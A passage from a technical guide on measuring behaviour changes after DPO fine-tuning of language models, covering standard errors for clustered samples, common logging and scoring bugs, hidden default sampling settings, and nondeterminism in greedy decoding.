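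If all 100 samples come from one prompt, the bound applies only to that prompt. Another prompt might produce the behaviour every time. Samples from the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information about the average over prompts than the same number of samples from different ones. With $m$ prompts and $k$ samples from each, the standard error of an average rate $r$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{mk}\,\big(1 + (k-1)\rho\big)},$$

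where $\rho$ is the correlation between two samples from the same prompt. The table uses a rate of 10 per cent and a correlation of 0.5. If one response to a prompt shows the behaviour, another response to it then has a 55 per cent chance of showing it too.

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Total samples | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
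| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8 points |

Treating the 1,000 samples in the last row as independent would give a standard error of 0.9 points, about a fifth of the correct one. Extra samples per prompt still help identify which prompts have changed, but adding prompts does more to make the estimated average precise.

Because the trained and reference models answered the same prompts, one can compare them by subtracting the reference model's rate from the trained model's on each prompt. The standard error of the average difference over $m$ prompts is the standard deviation of these differences divided by $\sqrt{m}$. For 100 prompts with an average difference of 8 points and a standard deviation of 30, the standard error is 3 points. This includes random variation from the choice of prompts and from sampling, but not variation between training runs. Measuring that requires repeating the training with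 other random seeds.

### Mistakes in logs and scoring code

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used DPO program, defines two similarly named metrics: "rewards/chosen" is the implicit reward of the preferred response, and "logps/chosen" is its log-probability. A reward of −1 at $\beta = 0.1$ means that the preferred responses have lost an average of 10 nats of log-probability. The reward starts at zero in every run, however likely the responses are, so it measures only the change in their likelihood, not its level.

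The program's "rewards/accuracies" metric is reward accuracy, not ranking accuracy. The logged averages are not enough to calculate ranking accuracy, which depends on the gap in each pair.

The margin in a training log is worth checking against the rewards and the loss. The sample log in Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* shows average rewards of 0.0536 and 0.0322 and a margin of 0.0021. The guide defines the margin as the difference between the two rewards, which is about 0.021, ten times the printed value. Because the DPO loss is convex, an average margin of 0.0021 implies an average loss of at least 0.692. The log shows 0.684, which is compatible with the larger margin but not the printed one. The software may have multiplied the margin by a $\beta$ of 0.1 twice.

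Chat models are trained with a chat template, which puts special markers around each turn of a conversation. Hugging Face's program adds the markers automatically if the dataset has a conversational format, but not if it is plain text. Someone who trains with the markers but scores without them measures the response's likelihood in a context that was rare in training. Leaving out the markers can also change greedy outputs and sampled rates.

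A model ends a response by producing an end-of-text token. If the scoring code leaves this token out, it measures the total probability of every response that begins with the recorded words. This can greatly overstate the probability of a short answer such as "Yes", which is also the start of "Yes, but only if it rains". A common cause of the omission is padding, the filler that makes all responses in a batch equally long. When a model has no separate padding token, Hugging Face's program pads with the end-of-text token, so scoring code that ignores every padding token also ignores the real ending.

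Hugging Face's program loads a model in a 32-bit format by default when given the model's name. The usual loading function instead uses the format in the model's settings, which is often 16-bit. If the trained and reference models use different formats, small rounding differences add up over hundreds of tokens and can look like an effect of training.

Checking before training that every implicit reward is zero and the loss is 0.693 catches several of these mistakes. This check can't detect an error that affects both models equally, such as a missing template. To find those errors, one can score a few pairs by hand and compare the results with the training program's values.

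### Hidden sampling settings

Software may also apply sampling settings that the user never chose. According to the manual page *Generative Models*, the popular text-generation program vLLM uses the model creator's recommended settings if the user gives none and the model comes with a file that lists them. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* lists a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

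These settings can hide a behaviour completely. If the software applies temperature before top-p, these settings remove an unwanted token with a 12 per cent probability in a two-way choice at temperature 1. A tester who thought the samples were drawn at temperature 1 would conclude that the behaviour almost never occurs.

A downloaded reference model may include a file of default sampling settings that the newly trained copy lacks. The software would then sample the two models differently, producing a difference in their outputs that DPO did not cause. Setting the temperature, top-p and top-k explicitly in every run avoids this.

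### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, but its output can still vary from run to run. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If the two most likely tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the response may then differ too.

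Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, using greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy on AIME'24, a set of difficult mathematics problems. BF16 is a common 16-bit number format, and FP32 is a 32-bit one.

| Model | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
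| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning, which give small differences more chances to grow. Yuan, Li and colleagues show a case where the token "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 per cent in one run, but "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent in another. They recommend FP32 for studies that rely on a single greedy run, or several sampled runs with error bars.

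Batching, together with rounding, helps explain why an online service gives different answers to the same request. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation is often exactly repeatable for a given batch, but a server processes each request alongside whatever others have arrived, which can change the order of the additions. Setting a random seed makes the sampling repeatable but does not prevent this change. Some software offers a mode that gives the same result for any batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this mode slows SGLang, another text-generation program, by about 34 per cent on average.

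Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, suggest a useful control. They ran each text through Qwen2.5-0.5B twice on its own, and the most likely token never changed at any step. When they ran the same texts in batches of 32, over 32,640 steps, the top token changed 320 times in BF16, 45 times in another 16-bit format with finer rounding, and never in FP32. In an earlier 16-bit test, every change happened where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart.

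However, one successful repeat is not enough to rule out an effect of batch size. In one of their tests, batch size made no difference for texts of 512 tokens, but it did for texts of 384 tokens in batches of 8 or 16.

In a DPO study, researchers can generate the reference model's greedy outputs at two batch sizes and count how often the behaviour changes. If the reference and trained models differ by no more than this count, the difference may be due to rounding. The logit gap at the token where two outputs diverge also helps to determine whether rounding is responsible. In BF16, 99.9 per cent of the shifts that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured in this gap were at most 0.375, so rounding is unlikely to explain why a token now leads by 2.

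### Reading the results together

The table below assumes that the margin has grown on held-out pairs. "Likelihood" is the change in the average log-probability of the preferred responses. The greedy column records changes in behaviour rather than wording, since the wording nearly always changes. The sampled rate is measured at temperature 1, and "changed" means that the difference exceeds rounding or sampling error.

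| Likelihood | Greedy behaviour | Sampled rate | Conclusion that the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Changed | Changed | Training affected behaviour under both settings. The probes outside the pairs can show whether responses similar to the preferred ones account for it. |
| Up | Same | Changed | Training changed how often the behaviour occurs without changing the model's top choices. Users see the effect only when the software samples. |
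| Up | Changed | Same | Small shifts probably reversed some near-ties. The greedy result says little about behaviour under sampling. |
| Up | Same | Same | The model learned to separate the pairs, with no detectable effect on this behaviour. The error bars show how large an effect the test could have missed. |
| Down | Changed | Changed | Displacement occurred. It was benign for this behaviour if the wanted rate rose, and harmful if it fell. |
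| Down | Same | Changed | As in the row above, but a greedy test would have missed the change. |
| Down | Changed | Same | Displacement occurred and some top choices changed, but the overall rate did not. The counts for each prompt may show gains and losses that cancel out. |
| Down | Same | Same | Displacement occurred without a detectable effect on this behaviour. Other behaviours may still have changed. |
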